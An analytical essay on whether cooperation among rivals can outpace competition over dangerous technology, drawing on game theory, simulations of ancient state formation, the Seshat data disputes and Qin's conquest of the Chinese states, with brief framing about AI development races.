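# Whether cooperation can outpace competition over dangerous technology: the record of empires, alliances and treaties, and what it implies for AI

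## What it would mean for cooperation to outpace competition

Competition can lead a whole society to an outcome that almost none of its members wanted. The spread of farming may be the largest example, and *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2023) describes how it happened. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger. When this growth led to conflict with foragers over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died, or took up farming themselves, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than foragers. Most people would probably have rejected the change, but Stone Age societies had no way to ask everyone or to coordinate on an answer.

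Archaeologists can roughly estimate the farmers' advantage. Bocquet-Appel compared data from 200 cemeteries and estimated that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10 after the change to farming, according to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* sets out a theory that early farming populations grew by 1% to 2% a year until disease and poor diet raised deaths to match births. At 1.5% a year, a village of 100 people would grow to nearly 2,000 in two centuries.

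The rest of the history is more complicated than Assadi's account. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that adult height generally fell when farming arrived, though not everywhere. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reviews newer work which found that foragers and farmers in many regions differed less in body size, diet and disease than the classic studies had reported. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* attributes the spread of farming beyond the Fertile Crescent partly to the transfer of ideas and much more to climate shocks. In a footnote, Assadi calls the competitive reading "at least a plausible interpretation" of the evidence. So competition was probably one cause among several, but the weaker point, that nobody chose the result or could have chosen it, still holds.

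Can rivals stop a process like this before it does irreversible damage? People have asked this about battleships and hydrogen bombs, and they now ask it about the companies and states building advanced AI.

### Why rivals do what none of them wants

*Competitive dynamics* are the pressure on rivals to adopt whatever gives an advantage, because those who do not adopt it lose ground. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) quotes an example from a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson. Britain and Russia could each build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off than before. On this reasoning, Britain should build, but Jervis points out that Nicholson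 never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

The omission matters because the railway may have been a *collective action problem*, in which each party gains by not contributing (here, by not holding back), though all would be better off if all contributed. Game theorists call the standard two-party version a prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, as told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each one freedom for testifying against the other. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

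A *stag hunt* looks similar and is a good deal easier to escape. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can go off alone after a hare. A stag is worth more, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, attaches numbers to both games:

| One party | The other party | First party's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | First party's payoff, stag hunt |
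|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 1 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| Defects | Defects | 2 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma column, defecting scores one point more whatever the other party does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so two sensible players end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. Trust does not help, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting. In the stag hunt column, a player who expects cooperation does best to cooperate, so once both hunters are cooperating, neither gains by leaving. The difficulty is reaching that point, since with these payoffs hunting stag is the better bet only for a player who is more than 75% sure that the other will do the same.

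Small changes in circumstances can turn one game into the other. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2009) describes two men in a rowing boat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, because one man rowing alone sends the boat in circles. If each man has his own pair of oars and no hot dinner is waiting on the far shore, each would rather leave the rowing to the other.

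Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma above have a 60% chance of meeting again after each round, and each can either always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect from then on. Over the whole run, two conditional cooperators get 7.5 each on average, while a defector facing one of them gets 7. Two defectors get 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets a defector gets 4. Cooperation is now stable between players who trust each other, but Skyrms stresses that they still need that trust.

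Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thinks it farfetched that two or three governments would fail to coordinate in a stag hunt, since they could simply talk. Jervis is more pessimistic, because governments cannot bind their successors and a state that supports the current arrangement may later turn against it. Fearon is probably right about two states whose only problem is coordination, but most rivalries involve other problems too. Coordination also gets harder with more parties. The philosopher David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot.

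One of these is the *security dilemma*, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a fleet of its own, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis accepts that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, so the rivalry was not purely a misunderstanding, but the British overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany.

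The *commitment problem* is that parties cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain they will later gain by breaking. It can arise even when they understand each other perfectly. Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if each helped the other harvest. But the farmer who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow. The other farmer knows this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. Hume's remedy is reputation, because a person who breaks a promise is never trusted again.

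Reputation can deter cheating only if the person cheated survives to respond. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer peace to an open gunfight. The prospect of future dealings can't keep them honest, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

Fearon finds the same problem wherever one state is growing stronger than another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year at 90% of this year, so the whole stream is worth 10. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.4 today and 0.7 from next year on, and war would reduce the declining state's total by 1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, it can get at most everything this year and 20% of each later year, because the rising state will then take the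 largest share it can without provoking a war. Waiting is therefore worth only 2.8. Both states would do better with a permanent split of 55 to 45 in the declining state's favour than with war, but the rising state cannot credibly promise this, because nothing will hold it to the promise next year. Fearon sees something of this in 1914. Russia might have liked to assure Austria and Germany that it would not exploit its growing strength in the Balkans, but the assurance would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth offering. Powell (2006) later argued that Fearon's several kinds of commitment problem share one basic mechanism.

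### Evolutionary futures and what could prevent one

Assadi calls a larger-scale version of what happened with farming an *evolutionary future*, one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The baseline is what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition started, if they could have. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied but that they might have reached by bargaining, as well as competition set up on purpose, such as an election or a market. Assadi also sets aside extinction, even where a failure to cooperate causes it. An evolutionary future could still turn out to be a decent one.

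Any one of three conditions could prevent it. One is a world government with a monopoly on force, which could ban practices that bring an advantage but lead to bad outcomes. Neither conquest nor agreement has ever produced such a government, and Assadi warns that one might become a tyranny with no outside world to compare itself with.

Strong multilateral coordination would let cooperation outpace competition without a ruler. Assadi's small-scale model is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s it limited the number of licences, divided its waters into numbered spots, assigned them to boats by lot and had each boat move along one spot a day. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

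A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. If attackers cannot reach a community, it can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. The foragers of the Andaman Islands may have been in this position until a farming people had ships that could reach them.

From these conditions Assadi derives a lower bound. Write W for world government, C for strong coordination and D for strong defensive advantage, and read the upright bar as "given":

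P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no W) × P(no C | no W) × P(no D | no W and no C)

Suppose someone puts the three factors at 70%, 60% and 80%, figures invented purely for illustration. Their product is about 34%. If the same person sees a 10% chance that humanity dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI first, the result falls to about 30%. This is a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, because such a future could also arrive under one of the three conditions, for example if a world government failed to act.

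The bound needs one strong assumption, which Assadi states openly, that an evolutionary future is certain to follow if all three conditions fail. Assadi's own examples give some reason to doubt this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently at a cost to their economies, and competition has not forced them to stop. Assadi answers that this slack may be temporary. People today live far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for selection to weed out institutions that do badly at any one level of it, but both could end. This answer is fair for the very long run but weaker for the next few decades. Anyone who thinks an evolutionary future would follow only half the time should halve the bound, to about 17% on the invented figures.

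Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility takes a specific set of highly confident beliefs, but a little less confidence is enough. Being 95% sure of a world government would lower the bound to 5%, and so would being about 63% sure of each condition, given that the earlier ones had failed.

### Two times to compare

Assadi's formula does not account for time. A treaty that takes forty years to put in place counts the same as one that takes four, even though only the four-year treaty would be useful in a rivalry that someone will win within ten years. Once someone proposes a restraint, cooperation outpaces competition if the rivals agree on it, adopt it widely enough and begin enforcing it before competition makes it useless. The restraint becomes useless if one rival's lead becomes decisive, the practice spreads too far to undo, or the people who wanted the restraint are gone or have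 come to want something else.

The time cooperation takes matters mainly in comparison with the time competition takes. Farming took thousands of years to spread, but foragers had no means of agreeing on anything at that scale, so the time they needed to reach an agreement was effectively infinite. Fast technological change can leave selection too little time to take full effect, as Assadi says, but it can also give one side a decisive lead before negotiations begin.

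Skyrms describes a model, built with Robin Pemantle, in which a small group of stag hunters and hare hunters learn from experience whom to hunt with, and occasionally one of them copies whoever is doing best. The outcome depends on the relative speed of these two processes. If the hunters learn about partners quickly and change strategy slowly, the stag hunters find each other, prosper, and gradually win over the rest. If partners stay random, everyone most likely ends up hunting hare. The result is encouraging for clubs and trading partners, but it applies less well to military rivals, who cannot avoid each other by choosing other partners.

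A restraint can also take effect in time and later fail, a problem that calls for different remedies than lateness does. Starting earlier, asking for less, or slowing the competition during talks can help prevent lateness. A restraint already in force fails when someone finds it worth breaking, or when the circumstances that protected it change, as they did for the Andaman Islanders once ships could reach them.

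Whether a restraint survives cheating depends largely on the *response window*, the time a party has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the rival's gain becomes decisive. For the gunslingers the window is zero. Verification, the means by which each side checks on the others, uses up part of the window because a party can't respond to a breach until it notices it. Jervis makes a related point about how badly exploitation would hurt a state. States with a "margin of time and error" can wait and see instead of matching every weapon a rival might be building, which also makes them less alarming to the rival. States often disagree about how long their window is. Jervis recounts that when American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents believed the United States could let the Soviet Union take the lead and still be safe, while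 its advocates believed that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

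## How war favoured larger and more cooperative societies

Competition between societies spread farming whether or not anyone wanted it. It may also have enabled millions of strangers to live together under one government, which most people do want. For most of history, humans lived in groups of a few hundred. The first states arose in Mesopotamia and Egypt about five thousand years ago, and the two largest today each have more than a billion people.

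This growth is puzzling, because holding a large society together is a collective action problem. The evolutionary biologist Peter Turchin, in *Multilevel Selection II*, describes a provincial ruler who would rather keep the province's taxes than send them to the king. If most provincial rulers break away, the king cannot coerce them all. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, cite a count of at least 29 independent powers in France by the end of the ninth century, after the Carolingian empire collapsed, and 55 a century later. Turchin argues that large states exist anyway because they tend to beat small ones.

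### How a costly institution can spread

*Cultural multilevel selection* is change in customs and institutions driven by competition both between groups and within them. The two kinds of competition often have opposite effects. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, point out that a state with many peoples benefits when people are ready to trust those outside their own ethnic group, but that people who do so are easily exploited by an ethnic mafia whose members cooperate only with each other. Professional bureaucracies and schools for officials have a similar weakness, since they benefit only the state as a whole while the burden falls on its parts. Parts of western Europe gradually lost both the bureaucracies and the schools after the Roman Empire fell.

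These institutions tend to decay within any one society, but a society that has them can organise more people, so it tends to defeat societies that lack them. The losers die, flee or adopt the victors' institutions. The biologists D. S. Wilson and E. O. Wilson summarised the general idea: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." An institution spreads if its advantage in competition between societies is larger than its tendency to decay within them.

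An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s states the balance exactly. Let p be the share of people in a group who follow a cooperative norm, and let W be the group's growth, meaning its size in the next generation divided by its size now. Write Δp for the change in that share inside the group. Then, averaging over groups in proportion to their size:

(average W) × (change in the overall share) = Cov(W, p) + E(W × Δp)

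The first term on the right, a covariance, measures how far groups with more cooperators outgrow the others. The second is the average change inside groups, with faster-growing groups counting for more. It is negative for a norm that costs its followers. The norm spreads overall when

Cov(W, p) > −E(W × Δp)

or in words, when the gain from competition between groups exceeds the loss inside them. Suppose two groups start with 100 people each, and the more cooperative one takes land from the other:

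| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Share cooperating before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| People after | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Share cooperating after | 75% | 15% | 51% |

Cooperation falls by five percentage points in each group but rises by one point overall, because the covariance of 0.06 exceeds the loss of 0.05 inside groups.

The result depends on how much the groups differ. If they had started with 60% and 40% cooperators, with the same advantage for each extra cooperator, the overall share of cooperators would have fallen from 50% to about 46%. Migration and intermarriage tend to make neighbouring groups alike, which weakens selection between them. Conquest followed by forced assimilation can strengthen it, because the victors replace all the losers' institutions with their own and remain as distinct from other groups as before.

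### A simulation of three thousand years of war

Turchin and colleagues turned this argument into a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They divided the land into squares 100 kilometres wide, and each square with agriculture began as an independent community.

Every community has two lists of traits, each either present or absent. The first list represents institutions that help large numbers of people cooperate. Communities seldom gain these traits and easily lose them. If a community had a 0.1% chance per step of gaining a missing trait and a 2% chance of losing one it had, then without war fewer than 5% of the possible traits would exist at any time. The second list represents military technologies such as chariots, mounted archery and heavy cavalry. Communities never lose these technologies, which start in the squares next to the Eurasian steppe, the grassland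 where horse-riding nomads lived, and spread from neighbour to neighbour.

Communities on a border attack in random directions. The attacker's power is

P = 1 + βUS

where S is the number of communities in its society, U is the average number of cooperative traits in each, and β is a constant. The defender's power follows the same formula, plus a bonus for high ground. An attack succeeds with probability

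(P of attacker − P of defender) / (P of attacker + P of defender)

and always fails if the attacker is the weaker side. Suppose β is 1 and each side has five communities, but the attacker's average four cooperative traits and the defender's only two. Their powers are 21 and 11, so the attack has a 31% chance of success. A mountain that adds 4 to the defender's power cuts this to 17%.

The winner annexes the square and may impose its cooperative traits on it. In real history this could mean religious conversion, a new ruling class, expulsion or genocide. The attacker is more likely to impose its traits if it has more military technologies, because they make victories more decisive. Cooperative traits spread only because the societies that have them win more often. The copying itself does not favour cooperation, because it also removes any cooperative traits the victor lacks. Any society can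 fall apart into its original communities, which is more likely if it is large and less likely if it has many cooperative traits.

To test the model, the team mapped every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres, century by century, and calculated how often each square of the map had belonged to one. There were 2,647 farming squares and three periods of a thousand years, which gave 7,941 data points. The full model explained 65% of the variation in them. It explained 16% when military technology no longer affected whether losers took on the victors' traits, 17% when the technology started in random places instead of beside the steppe, and 48% when the effects of mountains were removed.

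The 65% is a measure of fit rather than a forecast, because the team chose the model's settings partly by searching for values that matched the historical maps. That search probably raised the figure, but not by much, since the fit stayed around 50% or better across a broad range of settings.

Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, rebuilt the simulation from scratch and found that the published description differed from the original code in several places (military technology, for example, spreads only along the direction of an attempted attack). Their version matched the maps at least as well as the original, explaining 66%, 66% and 49% of the variation in the three periods. It also matched estimates of where people lived, but it produced nothing resembling particular empires. Even in the territory of the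 Roman Empire, most simulated societies were tiny at any moment, because each had at least a 5% chance of falling apart at every two-year step.

Madge and colleagues then changed one rule, so that societies preferred to attack weak neighbours. The fit fell to 22%, 39% and 26%. Large states now spread almost everywhere, including places where history had few, and it hardly mattered where military technology started. This is a serious problem for the original model, because real conquerors don't choose their victims at random. When the simulated societies don't either, they can build empires through easy victories, with much less help from military technology. Madge and colleagues suggest more realistic targeting rules, which might restore the fit, but they had not tested any.

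A later model, presented in Bennett (2022), *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, achieves a better fit through a different mechanism. It adds confederations of steppe nomads to a model of farming states. In the model, each state expands until it can no longer supply enough warriors at its borders. Cavalry appears north of the Black and Caspian Seas in 1000 BCE and takes about 500 years to spread across the steppe. Mounted tribes extort the farming states within reach, and form confederations once those states have about 6 million people. A state facing a militarily more efficient rival improves its own efficiency, which lets it grow larger and forces its neighbours to do the same. When a state can expand no further, its warrior class keeps growing until there is too little land to support it, and civil war splits the state in two.

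Bennett's model explains 73% of the variation in where large powers stood over the three thousand years. Without the nomads, it produces no very large states. It also produces none when military efficiency improves everywhere at a rate tied to world population, because then no state gains enough of an edge over the others. But the model contains no cooperative institutions. States differ in military efficiency and raise it by responding to threats, so it can spread even if less efficient states survive.

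Bennett concludes that institutions and trade were secondary in this period, but allows that they may explain some of the model's failures. For example, the model produces too few states in medieval Europe and too many giant ones. Some of the model's success comes from tuning. Bennett chose the threshold of 6 million people, for instance, because it makes the first confederation appear at the right date.

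So two models with different accounts of institutions fit much the same maps. The maps are fairly good evidence that military pressure from the steppe helped to create large empires, but much weaker evidence that it did so through selection among institutions, because neither study compared the institutions in its simulated societies with data on real ones.

### Testing war against other explanations

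In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues analysed 373 societies from 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. Their data came from Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies in a standard form. They measured each society's scale (its population, territory and largest settlement), the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. The measure of specialisation combined eleven features, including full-time bureaucrats, courts and examinations for officials.

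The team then looked for the factors in one century that best predicted these outcomes in the next. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 candidates:

| Type of explanation | Factors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Yield per hectare; time since farming began | Yield predicted all three outcomes; time since farming clearly predicted scale and hierarchy |
| Public goods and the economy | Infrastructure; irrigation; largest city; markets; money; writing and records | No clear effect |
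| Size | Population; territory | No clear effect |
| Conflict inside societies | Social classes; levels of hierarchy; cereal crops | No clear effect |
| Religion | Gods who punish wrongdoing; human sacrifice | No clear effect |
| War between societies | Range of weapons and armour; iron together with cavalry | Iron with cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three outcomes; weapons and armour clearly predicted hierarchy and government |

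The equation that the team fitted for scale gives a sense of the size of the effect:

scale next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

Scale is measured in powers of ten, so a rise of 1 means a society ten times as large. When iron and cavalry both arrive, the last variable goes from 0 to 2, which adds 0.32 to scale in the first century and roughly doubles the society's size. Growth then continues until the squared term stops it at a higher plateau. Eurasia followed a similar pattern, with empires of a few million square kilometres appearing three or four centuries after cavalry. Farming worked more slowly, as the first large state most often appeared two thousand years after a region adopted it, and 23% of the regions that farmed by 500 BCE still had no large state by 1500 CE.

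Turchin and colleagues argue against the idea that causation ran the other way, with large states developing better weapons because they had the people and money to do so. They say that stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare and that even China struggled to obtain enough horses. *Rise of the war machines*, an analysis of the same databank, also found that a state's population, territory and quality of government played no major part in the evolution of its military technology.

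It is harder to rule out a common cause of both military technology and larger societies. The same analysis found that connections between regions strongly predicted military technology, and well-connected regions would also have exchanged goods, scripts and religions, which could have helped societies grow. The 2022 test makes this explanation less likely, because it included markets, money, writing and some religious beliefs and found no clear effect from any of them. But the test used conditions in one century to predict the next, which is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment. Hawaii is closer to an experiment, because a single ruler united the islands soon after Western weapons arrived.

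Archaeologists and historians have also objected to the data. In 2019 the Seshat team reported in *Nature* that complex societies arose before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. Beheim and colleagues showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the team had treated the gaps as evidence that such beliefs were absent. When Beheim and colleagues excluded the missing data, the result reversed, and the Seshat team retracted the paper in 2021. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) discuss the case in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical approaches to history, and conclude that a whole research programme can depend on easily overlooked decisions about how to code data.

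Edward Slingerland and other historians and archaeologists, who were building a separate database of religious history, had already criticised Seshat's coding in 2020. The dispute was partly about whether research assistants had done work that needed specialists, and Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues replied in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* (2020). The critics also disputed single entries, saying that Seshat had followed a minority view of Shang China. Turchin responded in *they call it coding errors* that the critics were counting every difference between the two databases as a Seshat error.

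These disputes were about the 2019 paper. The 2022 test handled missing data better, filling each gap several times with different plausible values so that the results reflected the uncertainty. Weapons and fortifications probably also leave clearer traces than beliefs about gods. Still, the 2022 test relies on data coded by the same project, Seshat, and a separately built dataset would be a better check than another analysis of Seshat's data.

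Turchin restated the theory in a 2025 book, *The Great Holocene Transformation*, which credits competition between societies with creating oppression and inequality as well as institutions that improve people's lives. The archaeologist Gary Feinman, the economist Oded Galor and Nikolay Kradin, who studies the origins of states, responded to the book in 2026. According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, they are among those who question whether patterns across a sample of societies can support the causal conclusions. Feinman and Kradin co-authored the 2022 test, so some of the doubters know the data well.

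### Public goods, and land with no way out

The 2022 test counts against theories in which states grew because they supplied irrigation, roads or stored food. Models based on agriculture and public goods scored 23 to 63 points worse than those based on agriculture and war, on a standard measure that rewards accuracy and penalises extra variables. On that measure, a gap of 10 points leaves the weaker model with almost no support.

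Turchin and colleagues still think that public goods helped to sustain states that war had enlarged. Bennett had earlier found that population estimates for the Old World made sense if farmland inside large states supported three times as many people as farmland outside them, presumably because of better defence and shared infrastructure. People may have had good reasons to stay in a state, even if those reasons do not explain when and where states grew.

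The simulations assume that the losers of a war stay put, and the anthropologist Robert Carneiro offered an explanation for why they might. *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) compares the Amazon basin with the coastal valleys of Peru. Villages in the Amazon fought often, but there was plenty of forest, so the defeated could move away. The Peruvian valleys were narrow strips of farmland surrounded by desert, mountains and sea. Once the valleys had filled up, a defeated village had nowhere to go and had to submit. Villages became chiefdoms and then states. Carneiro called the barrier to escape *circumscription*.

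On Carneiro's theory, frequent war alone would not be enough to produce states, and some evidence supports this. *Carneiro and the Archaeology of War*, a prehistorian's comment, describes mass graves which suggest that the early farmers of Central Europe fought often, probably over good soil. States did not appear there until thousands of years later. But critics have asked whether war and population pressure were as decisive as Carneiro holds, and whether ideology mattered more. Many of the 22 sets of comments he answered in *Answers to Critiques* raised these questions.

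Circumscription and multilevel selection are compatible. Carneiro's theory of circumscription explains why a victory could enlarge a society instead of scattering its enemies, and multilevel selection explains why the enlarged society might hold together. Carneiro's theory is also the better candidate for explaining the first states, which existed long before cavalry. The 2013 simulation starts well after them and covers only the rise of very large states.

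### What happens when no rival is left

If war built cooperation in this way, it did so inside groups that had enemies. The term in Price's equation that favours a cooperative norm comes entirely from differences between groups, so it is zero when everyone belongs to one group. Suppose group A in the earlier example absorbed group B completely and 75% of the combined population cooperated. If the norm kept losing five percentage points a generation, fewer than half would cooperate after six generations. Bennett's simulation produces a similar pattern for a different reason. Large states have fewer rivals that can invade them, and all of the largest simulated empires collapsed from within.

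Bureaucracy burdens the people who sustain it but helps their society to win. A norm of restraint between groups lacks this advantage, because a society that gives up a useful weapon for everyone's sake becomes more likely to lose. Competition between groups therefore works against the norm too, and both terms in the equation can be negative.

None of this rules out cooperation among all groups. Several societies can form a league against a common enemy, and selection may favour the league while that enemy lasts. Societies can also learn from a danger before it destroys them, as Bennett's states do when a stronger neighbour appears, and they can copy or negotiate an institution without anyone losing a war. An agreement that includes every rival would have to rely on such foresight and bargaining, because no outside group would be left to defeat those who failed to cooperate.

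## How one power absorbs its rivals, and why it sometimes fails

When one state is growing strong enough to conquer its neighbours one at a time, they have an obvious reason to join forces while they are still stronger together. *Balancing* means arming or forming alliances to stop the strongest state from dominating the rest, and many scholars of international relations have treated it as close to a law. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern advocate, wrote in 1993 that dominance had led back to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". He had earlier written that independent states in ancient China behaved much as they did in Europe.

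In 221 BCE the western state of Qin brought the Chinese states under a single ruler by conquering the last of its six large rivals, several of which had once been stronger. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, asks how this happened in China when no state managed it in early modern Europe.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

Balancing worked in China for more than three centuries. In 656 BCE the northern state of Qi led an alliance that checked Chu, the great power of the south, and Jin checked Chu again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, overreached, and fell to a neighbour in 473. Wei attacked two of its neighbours in the fourth century and lost badly when Qi intervened.

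Qin spent most of this time on the defensive at the western edge of the system. In 505 it helped save Chu from Wu. Between 419 and 385 it lost large tracts along the Yellow River to Wei.

In 356 BC Qin's rulers began a series of reforms. They removed the nobility from government and appointed officials on merit. They set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages through which the court could reach individual households. Every registered man received land, and the state then taxed almost everything his family produced above subsistence. One estimate puts the tax at nearly two-thirds of a household's output, though no systematic analysis exists. Qin also introduced universal conscription. Soldiers who won could receive land, honours and servants, and those who deserted or lost could face torture or death.

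Qin's reformers copied most of these measures from Wei and other earlier contenders but applied them more thoroughly. Hui counts 161 wars involving at least one great power in the three centuries before the reforms. Qin started 11 of them, or about one every 27 years. From 356 to 221 it started 51 of 95, or one every two or three years, and won 47 of those 51.

Qin had to march east to reach its rivals, and the growing distance should have made its wars steadily harder. To limit this, its generals took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next campaign. They also killed many defeated soldiers so that the losing state could not soon rebuild its army.

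Qin often avoided a fair fight. In 341 its commander invited Wei's commander to peace talks, took him prisoner, and seized territory with little fighting. In 312 Qi and Chu, the two strongest states of the time, were allies. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. The furious king of Chu launched two badly planned attacks and lost both. Qi did not intervene.

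By 257 Qin held about half the territory in the system. An alliance under a general from Wei still defeated it in 247, and Qin responded by bribing officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. In 236 Qin gave up its gradual approach because its strategist Li Si feared that the other states might recover and unite. Qin conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. By then each state had an organised bureaucracy, which made it easier for Qin to take over the whole state and run it as new prefectures and counties.

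### Why the others did not unite

Chinese strategists understood the problem and had names for the two opposing policies. *Hezong* meant uniting the weaker states against the strongest, and *lianheng* was the strongest state's policy of dividing them. Statesmen were proposing *hezong* against Qin by the 330s and 320s, yet Qin's 51 wars of expansion met only eight allied responses. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did not press their victories far enough to stop its rise.

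Balancing against a conqueror is a collective action problem. A state that fights bears its own losses, but the benefits also go to threatened states that stay at home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of six states can raise the chance of stopping Qin by 10 percentage points by joining an alliance. Each state values its survival at 20 and loses 3 by joining. If all six join, each can expect 0.6 × 20 − 3 = 9, and if none joins, each can expect 0. But a state's own decision to join gains it only 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is less than the 3 it loses, so each does better to stay out whatever the others do.

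A greater danger can change this. If survival is worth 40, each state gains 4 from joining at a cost of 3, so all six should want to join. Qin can still buy off any one of them for slightly more than 1, even though the other five would then lose 4 each. Bribing an official can be cheaper still, because the official keeps the whole bribe and bears only a small part of the country's loss. If earlier defeats have weakened the six states so that each adds only 5 points to the chance of success, joining is again worth 2, less than the cost, and the alliance fails even though everyone sees the danger.

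The six states went through something like this sequence. At first they were busy fighting each other, and 27 of the 95 wars after 356 included attacks among them. Qin was also far from the obvious main threat, because Qi was the leading power from 341 and Qin did not catch up with it until 288. In 284 the other states finally formed a devastating alliance, but it was against Qi, and Qin encouraged it.

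After that, the danger from Qin was clear to everyone, but Han and Wei had already lost their best troops and Qi was in ruins. Five years later, Qin prepared to invade Chu and asked Zhao, the strongest of the other states, for a peace agreement so that Zhao would not attack it from behind. Zhao agreed, and Qin took the western half of Chu. When Qin attacked Zhao in 262, Zhao held out for two years, until Qin bribed Zhao officials to have their commander dismissed. Hui judges that by 257 the combined strength of the other six states no longer matched Qin's.

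So the rivals had at most 27 years between recognising the threat and losing the ability to outweigh it, and for much of that time several of them were too damaged to contribute. Hui warns against treating this as a fixed deadline, since the alliance of 247 won under a single commander. That victory also suggests that better cooperation could have saved the rivals quite late. Unified command worked, but the states adopted it only once, and one bribery campaign destroyed it.

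The other possible defence was to copy Qin's reforms. All six states had tried some of the same measures, but thorough reform takes time and resources that a defeated state may not have. It also hurts powerful people at home. Unless conquest is imminent, a nobleman might prefer keeping his office in a weaker kingdom to losing it in a stronger one.

### How often one power wins

To test whether China was an unlucky exception, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) assembled eight studies in *The Balance of Power in World History* of places and periods that balance-of-power theorists had mostly ignored. They cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, Rome's rise (in two chapters), India from about 600 to 232 BCE, the Chinese states, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 CE, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900 CE.

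To judge whether balancing had succeeded, the editors coded a system as balanced if it had two or more leading powers, and as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily, even when some independent neighbours remained. They also looked at behaviour, because states might have tried to balance and lost. An alliance counted as balancing only if its members aimed to check the state that might come to dominate everyone. Joining the strongest power against a local enemy counted as *bandwagoning*, which helps the conqueror. Internal reform and copying the leader's methods counted as balancing if states used them to resist the leader.

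Under these rules, domination was the usual outcome across the cases, and the editors conclude that much of the conventional wisdom fails outside Europe. They also compared the case studies with a larger dataset that classifies systems decade by decade. According to a reader's review, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), the book argues that balancing has played a role only about half of the time. That claim is second-hand and rather loose, so it does not establish a 50% chance of stopping the next conqueror.

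The coding rules also affect the answer. The Roman Empire counts as dominating its system although it never conquered the Parthian Empire to its east. That is reasonable if the question is whether the Mediterranean states kept their independence, but a stricter rule requiring one power to rule everybody would produce far fewer cases of domination. Under the rule for behaviour, the alliance that crushed Qi in 284 BCE could count as successful balancing because Qi had been the leading power, even though its defeat removed Qin's most dangerous rival. The case studies are also not a random sample, since Assyria, Rome and Qin are well known partly because they won.

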